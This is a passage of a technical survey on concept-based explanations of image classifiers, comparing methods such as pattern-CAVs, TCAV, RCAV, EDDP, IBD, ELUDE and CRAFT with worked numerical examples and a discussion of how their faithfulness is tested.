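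With larger autoencoders, non-negative combinations of the learned directions reproduced more of the supervised directions, and the codes predicted the supervised concept scores more accurately. Rocchi and colleagues call the first measure coverage (unrelated to the share of grid positions where a detector fires). But individual directions matched individual supervised concepts slightly less well, both in angle and in when they were active. Rocchi and colleagues recommend an expansion factor of about 2, or 4,096 directions for ResNet-50's last layer. Beyond that, coverage hardly improved and the individual matches continued to weaken.

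The recommendation depends heavily on how these scores behave. A set of directions can still reproduce everything it could before when more are added, so coverage tends to rise even if the new directions are meaningless. In a test on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, an autoencoder with random weights had a coverage of 0.87, compared with 0.17 for a trained one. The trained autoencoder predicted concept scores better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.71 against 0.32, but R² also tends to rise with the number of codes available for the prediction.

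The measures of individual matches have the opposite bias. They average over all the autoencoder's directions, so a direction for something unlabelled lowers the average even if it is meaningful. A larger autoencoder should find more such directions, which is one reason to use an unsupervised method. An expansion factor of 2 may therefore be a good size for matching these supervised concepts, but it is not an estimate of how many concepts the networks represent.

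Sparsity may also account for part of the effect. In the main experiments, Rocchi and colleagues allowed about 0.5% of the codes (about 20 of 4,096) to be active for each image. If they kept that percentage fixed while varying the size, an autoencoder twice as large could use twice as many directions per image. In a separate experiment, allowing more active codes also raised coverage and R² and weakened the match in angle. Holding the number of active codes constant would separate the effect of size from that of sparsity. Detecting splitting or absorption would also require following particular concepts, such as dogs or cars, from the smaller autoencoders to the larger ones.

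## The direction that detects a concept and the direction that changes it

Each concept has a decoding direction and an encoding direction, and the two generally differ. Projecting a feature vector onto the decoding direction measures how much of the concept the vector contains. When more of the concept is present, the vector moves along the encoding direction. UIBE's directions are at right angles partly so that adding "car" to a feature vector leaves its projection onto "red" unchanged, but this works only if the encoding direction for "car" matches its decoding direction. EDDP looks for both directions for each concept.

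### A signal and a distractor

Suppose that every feature vector in a layer with two channels has the form

x = a(1, 0) + b(1, 1),

where a is the amount of sky in a patch and b is the patch's brightness. Sky raises only the first channel, so its encoding direction is (1, 0). Brightness raises both. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use the same two directions in an abstract example. They call the first the signal and the second a distractor, meaning variation unrelated to the concept.

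The first channel alone gives a + b, which mixes sky with brightness. A detector has to subtract the second channel, so its direction is w = (1, −1):

w·x = (a + b) − b = a.

This reads off the amount of sky exactly, whatever the brightness. But moving x along w does more than add sky, because

(1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

One step along the detector's direction adds two units of sky and removes one unit of brightness. The detector's reading rises by 2, as it would if the step had only added the sky, but the new vector represents a darker patch.

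In two dimensions, a detector's weight vector w must be perpendicular to the distractor for its output to be unaffected by it. If the distractor's direction changes, w has to turn with it, whereas a change in the signal's direction requires changing only the length and sign of w. A classifier's weights can therefore depend more on the distractor than on the concept. In this example, the decoding and encoding directions agree only if the distractor is perpendicular to the signal.

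The problem was already familiar in brain imaging, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of the regions involved in a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. In one example, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets the larger weight even though it contains no information about the class. That weight helps cancel noise, which raises the correlation with the class from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

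### Estimating the encoding direction

Given a detector's readings z = w·x for many feature vectors, one can estimate the encoding direction as

ŝ = cov[x, z] / var[z].

Each entry of ŝ is a regression slope, the average change in one channel when the reading rises by 1. Haufe et al. and Kindermans et al. derived this estimator in different ways. Four patches are enough to apply the estimator to the example.

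| Sky a | Brightness b | Feature vector x | Reading z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |

The variance of z is 0.25, and the covariance of z is 0.25 with the first channel and 0 with the second. Dividing the covariances by the variance gives ŝ = (1, 0), the correct encoding direction.

Since z = w·x, the covariance cov[x, z] equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors. The estimate therefore needs only the detector and a collection of unlabelled vectors. If the vectors varied equally in all directions, Σw would be parallel to w, and the same direction would both detect the concept and change it.

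The estimator assumes that the distractor varies independently of the concept. Otherwise it returns

ŝ = (1, 0) + (cov[a, b] / var[a]) (1, 1).

If patches with sky were on average half a unit brighter than those without, the estimate would be (1.5, 0.5), which again mixes sky with brightness. The formula corrects for what the detector cancels, but it can't separate properties that occur together in the data.

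To test whether weights and encoding directions differ in a real network, Kindermans and colleagues examined individual neurons in VGG-16. They subtracted the estimated signal, ŝz, from each neuron's input and measured how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. If the encoding direction is good, the remainder should predict the output poorly. A neuron's own weights did reasonably well as an encoding direction in the first layer, but hardly better than random directions in the higher layers. The covariance estimate did much better, but this is less informative than the poor result for the weights. The estimate did well partly because it is designed to make the covariance between the remainder and the output zero on the images used to fit it, though the test used new images.

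### Pattern-CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply the same idea to concept activation vectors. They replace the reading z with the concept label t:

h = cov[x, t] / var[t].

For a label with two values, this reduces to the difference of means, so that difference estimates the encoding direction. For the four patches in the table, it is (1.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0). The vector h is called a pattern-CAV, and a vector of classifier weights is called a filter-CAV.

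Rescaling a channel changes the two kinds of vector in opposite ways. If a channel is multiplied by 1,000, the concept moves feature vectors 1,000 times as far along it, and the pattern-CAV's entry for that channel grows by the same factor. A logistic classifier without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions with a weight 1,000 times smaller, so its direction turns away from the channel even though the concept now has a larger effect there.

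Pahde and colleagues compared pattern-CAVs and vectors from a support vector machine with a known direction. They made pairs of images with and without a concept by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of children's hands, and changing body parts of synthetic birds. They took the change in the layer's output within a pair as the true direction. Pattern-CAVs had a higher cosine similarity with it than the support vector machine's vectors did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from those without.

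This measure favours pattern-CAVs, because a pattern-CAV computed from complete pairs is exactly the average of the true directions. The result still confirms that classifier weights can point well away from the change a concept causes.

Correcting a network is a more independent test. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to diagnose skin lesions after adding timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images, so the timestamp became a shortcut. They then fine-tuned each network with a penalty on the squared sensitivity of its output to the concept vector. In VGG-16, a heatmap method assigned the timestamp a 0.62 share of relevance without correction, 0.55 after correction with the support vector machine's vector, and 0.26 after correction with the pattern-CAV.

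The gain was smaller in the other networks. In ResNet-18, accuracy on images that all had a timestamp rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the pattern-CAV, compared with 0.59 with the support vector machine. But accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76, so the penalty probably also removed something useful. In EfficientNet, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 0.55 to 0.61 and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.01.

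### The TCAV score

To measure a concept's influence on a class, Kim and colleagues calculate how the class score h_k changes when the layer's output f(x) moves slightly along a concept vector v of length 1:

S_k(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with S_k(x) > 0.

The derivative describes how the class score changes when more of the concept is present, so v should be the encoding direction. Suppose the class score equals the second channel of the example, which depends on brightness but not on sky. Its gradient is (0, 1). Along the encoding direction (1, 0), the derivative is correctly 0. Along the detector's direction, scaled to length 1, it is −0.71 for every image. The TCAV score is then 0, which wrongly suggests that sky lowers the class score in every image.

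Kim and colleagues used classifier weights for v. Pahde and colleagues tested the alternative, pattern-CAVs, on synthetic birds whose class depended on a single body part, while the other parts were random. A network that classifies these birds correctly must use that part, so TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet, pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance from 0.5, while vectors from four kinds of linear classifier did not. In ResNet-18, all the vectors reached the maximum. This measure is lenient because a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, even though a score of 0 would mean that a bird's defining part lowers the score of its class.

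The t-test over about 500 retrained vectors is two-sided and corrected for multiple testing. With so many runs, even a small but consistent deviation from 0.5 can be statistically significant. A consistent deviation also doesn't show that the vector isolates the concept, because a classifier can rely on the same distractor in every run.

### RCAV

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replace the derivative with a step of definite size. Their method, RCAV, measures the change in the probability p_k of the class:

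s_k(x) = p_k(f(x) + αv/‖v‖) − p_k(f(x)).

They use a step size α of 10. The score for the class is

S = (share of the class's images with s_k(x) ≥ 0) − 0.5,

which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Doumanoglou and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1, so they presumably double it.

RCAV's finite step accounts for nonlinearity in the later layers, which TCAV's derivative misses. Pfau and colleagues tested both methods on images of lymph node tissue by changing the contrast by 3% and recording how the network's predictions changed. They then checked whether each method could identify which of two images was more sensitive to contrast. In the layer least favourable to TCAV, RCAV was right for 92% of the pairs and TCAV for 45%, slightly below chance. In three other layers, RCAV was right for 83 to 91% and TCAV for 68 to 70%.

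Pfau and colleagues also use a different significance test. They shuffle the concept labels among the training examples, learn a vector from each shuffled set and compute its score. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as far from zero as the score from the unshuffled labels. To look for false positives, they chose concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks. The table gives the share of GoogLeNet results with p below 0.05, before correction for multiple testing.

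| Significance test | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 93% | 100% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| Comparison with vectors from shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |

Most of the improvement comes from the test, though the score helps too. After correction, RCAV had no false positives for textures and sharks or for colours and aprons, while all of these associations were still significant under TCAV with its t-test. The percentages are consistent with only 15 shark tests, presumably three textures in five layers. Counting the texture results as false positives also assumes that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks.

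TCAV and RCAV scores can both be uninformative at the last convolutional layer. In many networks, only averaging over the grid and a linear layer follow it, so moving along a fixed direction changes a class score by the same amount for every image. Every TCAV score is then 0 or 1, even if the effect is tiny. Pfau and colleagues note that RCAV's score would also always be 0.5 or −0.5 if the rest of the network were linear. Vectors from shuffled labels would get equally extreme scores, so no score could be statistically significant.

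RCAV partly avoids this because it uses probabilities, which also depend on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a concept raises the score for "beach" by 2, "coast" by 1 and "office" by 0. The concept raises the probability of "coast" if the image is about equally likely to be a coast or an office, but lowers it if the image is about equally likely to be a coast or a beach. TCAV would count the effect on "coast" as positive in both cases.

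Pfau and colleagues also used classifier weights as v, but v should be an encoding direction for a finite step, just as it should for a derivative. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore run RCAV with encoding directions. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifier weights are still better for detecting and locating a concept.

### EDDP's signal vectors

In an unsupervised basis there are no labels from which to compute a pattern-CAV, so Doumanoglou and colleagues apply the covariance formula to the detectors' readings. They call the results signal vectors. Their model of a feature vector includes all the concepts at once:

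x = α_1s_1 + … + α_Is_I + distractors + constant,

where s_i is the encoding direction of concept i and α_i is its signal value, the amount present.

With several concepts, the independence assumption fails predictably. A patch of a car is usually not a patch of a tree, so a high signal value for "car" comes with a low one for "tree". Suppose the encoding directions are (1, 0) for cars and (0, 1) for trees. Four car patches have the vectors (3, 0), (3, 2), (5, 0) and (5, 2), and four tree patches have (0, 3), (2, 3), (0, 5) and (2, 5).

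| Estimate of the direction for "car" | Result |
|---|---|
| Covariance formula, all patches | (1, −0.69) |
| Difference of means, cars minus trees | (3, −3) |
| Covariance formula, car patches only | (1, 0) |

The first two directions mean "more car and less tree". They are suitable for predicting what would happen if a car replaced a tree, but they don't isolate the effect of the car. Among the car patches alone, a stronger car signal doesn't come with a weaker tree signal, so the formula finds the right direction. EDDP therefore computes each signal vector only from positions where the concept's detector fires.

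This relies on differences in strength among patches that all contain the concept. If the strongest car readings come from close-up photographs, for instance, the signal vector will include whatever else changes in a close-up. Doumanoglou and colleagues assume that the signal values of different concepts are independent within these patches, which is plausible for "car" and "tree" but less so for "car" and "wheel".

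The formula also needs accurate signal values. Apart from distractors and a constant, detector i reads

w_i·x = α_i (w_i·s_i) + Σ_(j≠i) α_j (w_i·s_j),

so it responds to other concepts unless w_i is perpendicular to their encoding directions. The filter-signal orthogonality loss penalises the cosine between each detector's direction and the signal vectors of all the other concepts, using a root mean square over the pairs. Only the EDDP-C variant includes this loss.

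The loss doesn't require the encoding directions to be at right angles. Suppose they are (1, 1) for a whole car and (0, 1) for a wheel, 45 degrees apart. A car detector along (1, 0) doesn't respond to the wheel direction, and a wheel detector along (−1, 1) doesn't respond to the car direction. Separate decoding and encoding directions can thus represent related concepts together when an orthogonal basis can't. However, when there are more concepts than channels, the detectors can't all satisfy the condition exactly.

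### Recovering known directions

EDDP's signal vectors can also be tested on the synthetic data with eight channels and three concepts, where its detectors reached an IoU of 1, since the true encoding directions are known. Doumanoglou and colleagues drew signal values between 0 and 2.25 for absent concepts and between 2.75 and 5 for present ones, and added distractors of random strength.

The first test used the true signal values in the covariance formula. The formula recovered the encoding directions almost perfectly when it used only positions with the concept, but less reliably when it used all positions. The second test ran the full method without the true values, and the resulting signal vectors also matched the encoding directions.

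The recovered signal values had a root mean square error of 0.06 after subtracting the averages. Without the orthogonality loss, the error was 0.31 and the signal vectors were less accurate. The true values have a standard deviation of about 1.45 over all positions. But the signal vectors are computed from the variation among positions with the concept, where the standard deviation is only 0.65, so an error of 0.31 is nearly half as large as that variation.

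Even without the loss, the detectors assigned every position to the right concept. Good segmentation scores therefore don't guarantee that a detector measures the amount of a concept accurately, or that the encoding direction derived from it is right.

### Following the features of an optimised image

Nobody knows the true encoding directions in real networks, so Doumanoglou and colleagues compare the signal vectors with what happens when an image changes to contain more of what a detector detects.

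1. They select images in which the detector fires.
2. Using Deep Dream, a technique that adjusts an image's pixels step by step, they increase the projection onto w at the positions where the detector fired.
3. They record the feature vectors at those positions after each step and fit a straight line to them.
4. They measure the cosine similarity between this line, the "dreaming direction", and the signal vector.

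In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the signal vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the dreaming direction. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far from exact agreement but much closer than random directions in 512 dimensions, where the cosine is typically about 0.04. Agreement was clearly worse when the signal vectors came from all positions instead of only those with the concept.

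The check is informative because the optimisation changes pixels. If it changed the feature vector directly, the quickest way to raise w·x would be to move along w. Changes to an image can't produce every movement in feature space, so the path the features take depends on how the network turns images into features. Agreement between that path and the signal vector is evidence that the vector describes a change in features that changing an image can produce.

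However, the same detector determines both directions. The signal vector describes how features vary with w·x in real photographs, and the dreaming direction describes how they change as the optimisation raises w·x. If a detector responds to a mixture of dogs and grass, both directions may contain that mixture and still agree closely. Close agreement therefore can't establish that a direction stands for a single concept, that its name is right or that the network uses it for classification. Optimised images also look unlike photographs, so features may change differently during optimisation than they would if the scene itself changed.

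The check also seems insensitive to errors from other concepts. Removing the orthogonality loss made the signal values about five times less accurate in the synthetic data, but about 90% of the signal vectors also exceeded 0.7 for EDDP-U, which doesn't use that loss. A stricter test would insert a known object into photographs, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps, and compare the resulting change in the feature vectors with the object's signal vector. The detector would then determine the signal vector but not the change it is compared with.

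## Splitting a class score into concept contributions

A user who wants to know why a network chose "living room" needs something simpler than hundreds of directions. The usual answer is a short list of concepts, each with a heat map and a share of the class score, such as 25% for walls and 9% for sofas. The shares are easiest to calculate at the last convolutional layer, if the network then averages each channel over the grid and computes the class scores as weighted sums. In such a network,

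class score = c·a + constant,

where a is the averaged feature vector and c is the class vector, which contains the last layer's weights for that class.

### Splitting the class vector with IBD

IBD writes the class vector as a weighted sum of concept directions and a residual:

c = β_1q_1 + … + β_nq_n + r.

The q_i are directions learned from Broden's labels, the β_i are their weights, and the residual r is the part of c that the chosen concepts don't account for. Zhou and colleagues choose the concepts greedily. At each step they try every remaining concept, refit all the weights by least squares, and keep the concept that leaves the shortest residual. They allow only positive weights because they consider negated concepts harder to understand.

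Suppose a layer has three channels and the class vector for "living room" is (2.2, 1.6, 1). The candidate directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for wall, (1, 0, 0) for sofa and (0, 0, −1) for sky. Wall alone would have a weight of 2.6 and leave a residual of length 1.28, while sofa alone would leave 1.89. Sky would need a negative weight, so it can't shorten the residual at all. IBD therefore starts with wall. Adding sofa changes the weight of wall to 2:

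(2.2, 1.6, 1) = 2(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1(1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1).

A weight of −1 for sky would remove the residual completely. The residual here is the absence of sky, which is evidence that a person could easily understand but that IBD cannot represent.

To explain an image, one multiplies each part of the class vector by the image's features. Suppose the grid has two positions, with feature vectors (2, 6, 1) on the left and (4, 2, 3) on the right. Their average is (3, 4, 2).

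| Part of the class vector | Map, left | Map, right | Contribution (average) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 12 | 8 | 10 | 67% |
| Sofa | 2 | 4 | 3 | 20% |
| Residual | 1 | 3 | 2 | 13% |
| Whole class vector | 15 | 15 | 15 | 100% |

Each contribution is the average of its map, because averaging before or after the weighted sum gives the same result. The bottom row is the class activation map (CAM), a standard heat map for a whole class. In this example the CAM is the same on both sides, but the separate maps show stronger evidence from the wall on the left and from the sofa on the right.

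The sofa contributes 2 on the left whether or not the sofa detector fires there, because IBD's contributions don't use the detectors' thresholds. A positive contribution therefore doesn't always mean the concept is present.

The residual's share also depends on the image. If the third channel averaged 12 instead of 2, the residual would contribute 12 out of 25, or 48%, even with the same class vector and concepts.

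### IBD's explanations of real images

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a network classifies an image as "topiary garden". Hedge contributes 20.99% of the score, palm 7.57%, tail 6.60%, brush 5.72%, sculpture 5.17%, sheep 4.53% and flower 3.44%, with a residual of 45.97%. Tail and sheep may appear because topiary gardens often have hedges in the shape of animals. In a second example, wall contributes 24.8% of the "living room" score, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%, and the residual is 40.2%. The concepts in both examples are plausible, but more than 40% of each score remains unexplained.

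The weights β_i don't depend on the image, so one can also use them to compare classes or networks. Zhou and colleagues found that "shoe" was important for "shoe shop" in all four networks they compared. VGG-16 also relied on "boot" and "price tag", and AlexNet on "glass" and "check-in desk". For this comparison they replaced the final layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet with averaging and a single weighted sum, then retrained the networks, so the results for these two describe modified versions.

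The contributions and the residual add up to the entire score, which is why Zhou and colleagues call their explanations faithful. But any set of directions, even random ones, would account for the entire score this way, because the residual is whatever they leave unexplained. The decomposition is informative only if a few concepts explain much of the score and each direction represents the concept it is named after.

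They also compared IBD with earlier explanations based on heat maps or single units in a study with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They report that IBD's explanations did better and gave people a correct sense of how accurate a network is. The study is useful evidence that people can understand the explanations, but weaker evidence that the percentages are correct, because a person can recognise the better network without knowing whether hedges account for 21% of a score.

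### Negative weights and unlabelled directions in ELUDE

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, allow negative weights and try to make the unexplained part small enough to inspect. Unlike IBD, their method does not split the class vector. It fits a simple model that predicts which class the network will choose, using labels that people have given to each image:

scores = W t(x) + V U f(x).

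The list t(x) has a 1 for each labelled attribute present in the image and a 0 for each one absent. The vector f(x) contains the network's averaged features. The matrix U reduces these features to r numbers, one for each unlabelled direction. W and V contain the weights for each class.

Ramaswamy and colleagues fit W first, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and then fit U and V to improve the predictions. If they trained all three together, U and V could copy the network's last layer without using the labels. Keeping r small limits the number of directions to interpret.

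The first experiment used 112 object and part labels from ADE20K to explain a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. When the network's answers were grouped into indoor and outdoor scenes, six labels were enough to predict 95.7% of them. The weights were +2.14 for sky, +1.44 for tree and +0.87 for building, against −1.59 for floor, −1.32 for wall and −0.61 for ceiling. Before the constant is added, a street with sky, trees and buildings thus scores +4.45, and a room with a floor, walls and a ceiling scores −3.52.

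The labels explained much less when there were more classes. The table gives the share of images for which the simple model chose the same class as the network. The last two rows are for networks that identify bird species.

| Network | Classes | Labels alone | Labels and unlabelled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classifier, indoor or outdoor | 2 | 95.7% | – |
| Scene classifier, groups of scenes | 16 | 46.2% | over 75% with 8 directions |
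| Concept bottleneck model, birds | 200 | 29.4% | over 80% with 8 directions |
| ResNet-18, birds | 200 | 26.6% | over 80% with 32 directions |

The scene classifier was trained on different images, so Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how well a weighted sum of all its features could reproduce its predictions on ADE20K. The resulting upper bounds were 97.7% for two classes and 78.0% for 16. The 16-class explanation with eight unlabelled directions is therefore close to the best possible result for this type of model.

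The 46.2% for labels alone is less impressive than it looks. The model correctly predicted 99.0% of the network's "home or hotel" answers and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but none for seven of the 16 groups. ADE20K has many images of homes and hotels, so a model that always answered "home or hotel" would also agree with the network fairly often.

The low figure for the concept bottleneck model is more surprising, because that network was designed to classify birds from the same 112 attributes. This is partly because the network uses graded values, such as 0.7 for a black throat, while ELUDE uses only zeros and ones. Making the network's attribute values nearly binary also lowers its accuracy considerably. On average, the explanation and the network's weights shared only two of their ten most important attributes for a species.

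The unlabelled directions are easier to examine than IBD's residual. When Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest and lowest values along these directions, some directions seemed to represent castle-like buildings, shop windows or golf courses. Adding these concepts to the labelled list could reduce the number of unlabelled directions. However, unlabelled directions can also represent attributes that are already labelled. Part of the gain from adding these directions may therefore come from measuring an attribute such as sky more precisely than a yes-or-no label does.

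ELUDE's weights also don't show that the network uses the attributes. People supply the attribute labels, and ELUDE only fits a model to predict the network's outputs from them. A network might recognise rooms by their lighting, for example, and "floor" would still be a good predictor of "indoor". IBD calculates its contributions from the network's weights and features, so they reflect the network's computation more closely, even though IBD leaves a large residual.

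### Concept contribution maps in EDDP

EDDP's explanations use both of its directions for each concept. To obtain a concept contribution map, Doumanoglou and colleagues multiply the encoding direction's effect on the class score by the detector's reading at each position. For concept i at position p, the contribution is

(c·ŝ_i)(v_(p,i) − v⁰_(p,i)),

where ŝ_i is the estimated encoding direction. The value v_(p,i) is the detector's reading relative to its threshold, and v⁰_(p,i) is the corresponding reading for a baseline.

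The factor c·ŝ_i is the same for every image. Like the TCAV score, it has to use the encoding direction, because the detector's direction could make a concept seem to affect a class that it doesn't influence.

The baseline is an artificial feature map for which the network's prediction is highly uncertain. Doumanoglou and colleagues construct it as in uncertainty region alignment, by moving each feature vector onto the decision boundaries of all the concept detectors and then applying the ReLU. Because the ReLU can move the vector off these boundaries, they must also compute concept readings for the baseline. The explanation accounts for the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's.

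A concept can support a class by being absent. If c·ŝ is −2 for "train", the reading is −1.5, and the baseline reading is 0, the contribution is (−2) × (−1.5) = +3. The map may therefore highlight regions that don't contain the concept. IBD can't represent this kind of evidence with positive weights. It can still lower a class score when an expected concept is missing, because a projection can be negative.

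### The correction and the residual

The simple readings don't quite add up to the difference in class scores, because each detector also responds somewhat to other concepts. Suppose the grass detector rises by 0.5 for each unit of "baseball stadium", and the readings are 1 for grass and 3 for stadium. If the true amount of stadium is 3, it accounts for 1.5 of the grass reading, so the true amount of grass is −0.5. With c·ŝ = 2 for grass and baseline readings of 0, the simple contribution is +2 and the correction is −3. The total is −1, so grass counts as evidence against the class after the correction.

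The full decomposition is

difference in class scores = image's concepts − baseline's concepts + correction + residual.

Doumanoglou and colleagues applied the method, with 512 direction pairs, to a photograph that a ResNet-18 correctly classified as a baseball field. The class score was 19.7 and the baseline score was 0.0003. The residual was 0.28, or about 1.4% of the difference between the two scores. The strongest support came from the presence of "batter's box" and "baseball stadium" and the absence of "train" and "forest road".

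The correction kept the sign of nine of the concepts that Doumanoglou and colleagues discuss, including batter's box, baseball stadium and tree. It reversed the sign of eight: sky, wall, pool table, train, highway, outdoor volleyball court, airplane and one of two directions labelled "grass". They attribute the reversals to imperfect training of the directions and note that many of the eight had nearly the same contribution in the image as in the baseline.

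"Train" was one of those marginal cases, so its strong support for "baseball field" apparently comes almost entirely from the correction. The heat maps don't include the correction, but the numbers printed with them do. For the eight concepts with reversed signs, the number therefore has the opposite sign from the map as a whole. A user could reasonably trust "batter's box", but would have little reason to believe that the absence of a train mattered.

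EDDP's small residual is also weak evidence that its concepts explain the score well. With 512 independent directions in 512 channels, the detectors' decision boundaries all meet at only one point, so in theory the residual should be zero whatever concepts the directions represent. IBD's topiary explanation uses only seven concepts and leaves a 46% residual, so the two residuals aren't comparable. If a user sees only the ten largest of EDDP's 512 contributions, the other 502 are in practice unexplained, even though they have names.

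### Sobol indices in CRAFT

These sums are exact only when the final layer is linear. Further from the output, a concept's effect can depend on how much of it is already present and on which other concepts are present. For networks with several layers after the last convolutional one, Zhou and colleagues replace the class vector with the gradient of the class score, averaged over the grid, as in Grad-CAM, an extension of CAM, so each image has its own decomposition. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and Fel and colleagues point out that gradients become noisier further from the output.

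For example, suppose the class score rises from 0 to 1 as the amount of wheel increases from 0 to 1, and then stays constant. In an image with an amount of 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient method assigns wheel no importance, even though removing the wheel would lower the score from 1 to 0.

CRAFT measures larger changes directly. It starts with an image's NMF codes and follows four steps.

1. It multiplies each code by a separate random number M_i between 0 and 1.
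2. It reconstructs the activation from the altered codes.
3. It runs the actual later layers on this activation to obtain a class score Y.
4. It repeats this many times and estimates how much of the variation in Y depends on each concept.

The result is the total Sobol index,

T_i = E[Var(Y | all M_j except M_i)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every concept except i is fixed. This includes the concept's interactions with the others. If the later layers respond only to a car together with a wheel, so that Y = M_1M_2, the total index is 4/7, or 0.57, for each concept. The two indices add up to 1.14 because each includes the full interaction, so one can't read them as percentages of the class score.

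Sobol indices aren't proportional to the contributions, even in a linear network. If Y = 3M_1 + M_2, the intact concepts contribute 3 and 1, or 75% and 25%, but their indices are 0.9 and 0.1 because variance depends on the square of each contribution. The indices would be the same for Y = −3M_1 + M_2, so a high index doesn't show whether a concept supports the class or counts against it. At a last layer followed only by averaging and a weighted sum, Sobol indices therefore contain less information than signed contributions. They are more useful in earlier layers.

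Fel and colleagues report that removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. This supports the Sobol ranking, but the indices only describe the reconstructed activations. Anything NMF misses in the original activation never reaches the later layers during the test, so it has no index and doesn't appear as a residual. This could matter a great deal because a small set of NMF directions misses much of a layer's output. Changing the codes independently can also produce combinations that rarely occur in photographs, such as a strong wheel signal with almost no car.

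### What the explanations omit

The table compares the four methods.

| | IBD | ELUDE | EDDP | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the method explains | Class score | Chosen class | Score relative to an undecided baseline | Variation in the class score |
| Unexplained part | Residual with a share | Small set of unlabelled directions, plus remaining errors | Small residual, but many minor concepts | Reconstruction error, not reported in the indices |
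| Concepts that count against a class | Excluded | Included | Included | Included, but without a sign |
| Interactions | None | None | None | Included, but not shown separately |
| Layers far from the output | Gradient approximation | Not tested | Not tested | Runs the actual later layers |

For IBD and EDDP, the lack of interactions is harmless at a linear last layer, because the class score is a sum there. In ELUDE it can cause errors, because its inputs are labels instead of features. For example, a bed might raise a network's score for "bedroom" in a house, but raise its score for "furniture shop" when price tags are nearby. ELUDE can give each label its own weight for each class, but it can't give a separate weight to the combination of bed and price tags.

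Explaining one class score also doesn't fully explain the choice between classes. Suppose walls add 10 to "living room" and 11 to "bedroom", while a sofa adds 3 to "living room" and nothing to "bedroom". An explanation of the "living room" score lists walls first, although they slightly favour "bedroom" and the sofa decides the result. Doumanoglou and colleagues note that EDDP can also explain the score of a class that the network did not choose. Subtracting the "bedroom" contributions from the "living room" contributions would give −1 for walls and +3 for the sofa, which better explains why the network chose "living room" over "bedroom".

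## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network

An explanation can account for a whole class score and still give the wrong reasons for it. Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that make sense to people aren't necessarily the ones a network uses. Researchers therefore test explanations for faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the network computes. They use the term for at least four questions.

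| Question | Usual test |
|---|---|
| Do the concepts rebuild the activations? | Reconstruction error |
| Does the network give the same output on the rebuilt activations? | Completeness, or a comparison of class probabilities |
| Does removing or adding a concept change the output as the explanation predicts? | Deletion and insertion curves |
| Does the explanation change when the network does? | Randomisation |

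### Rebuilding the activations

For n feature vectors with D channels, the mean squared reconstruction error is

MSE = ‖A − UWᵀ‖² / (nD).

A small error can still change the network's answer. Suppose a layer has two channels and an image has the averaged feature vector (10, 1). The score for "shoe shop" is 4 times the second channel, and the score for "office" is always 2.

| Vector | Squared error | Shoe shop | Office | Answer |
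|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (10, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 | Shoe shop |
| Reconstruction (10, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | Office |
| Reconstruction (0, 1) | 100 | 4 | 2 | Shoe shop |

The first reconstruction loses 1% of the vector's squared length and reverses the answer. The second loses 99% and changes nothing.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in real networks. They compared ICE and CRAFT, which both use NMF, in six combinations of network and dataset. ICE had the lower reconstruction error in all six, but in three of them its reconstructions distorted the class probabilities more than CRAFT's did. CRAFT's reconstructions could also change the network's predictions. For images of trains that the network had classified correctly, it classified only about 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions correctly.

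### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a network can classify images from the concept scores alone. They project the feature vectors onto the concept directions, train a small additional network to turn these projections back into activations, and run the original network's later layers on the result. The completeness score is

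completeness = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_network − A_guess),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy reached this way, A_network is the original accuracy and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. With ten equally common classes, A_guess is 0.10. If the network is right for 90% of the images and the concepts alone give 74%, the completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

A high score shows that the concepts together contain enough information to classify the images, but they may still explain nothing. If the last layer computes weighted sums, the ten class vectors are a complete set of directions, because projecting onto them gives the ten class scores without their bias terms. An explanation based on them would be circular, since it would attribute the label "golf ball" to the image's resemblance to a golf ball. Any D independent directions are also complete, whatever they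 represent. The additional network makes the test even more lenient, because it may extract information that a person could not get from the concept scores.

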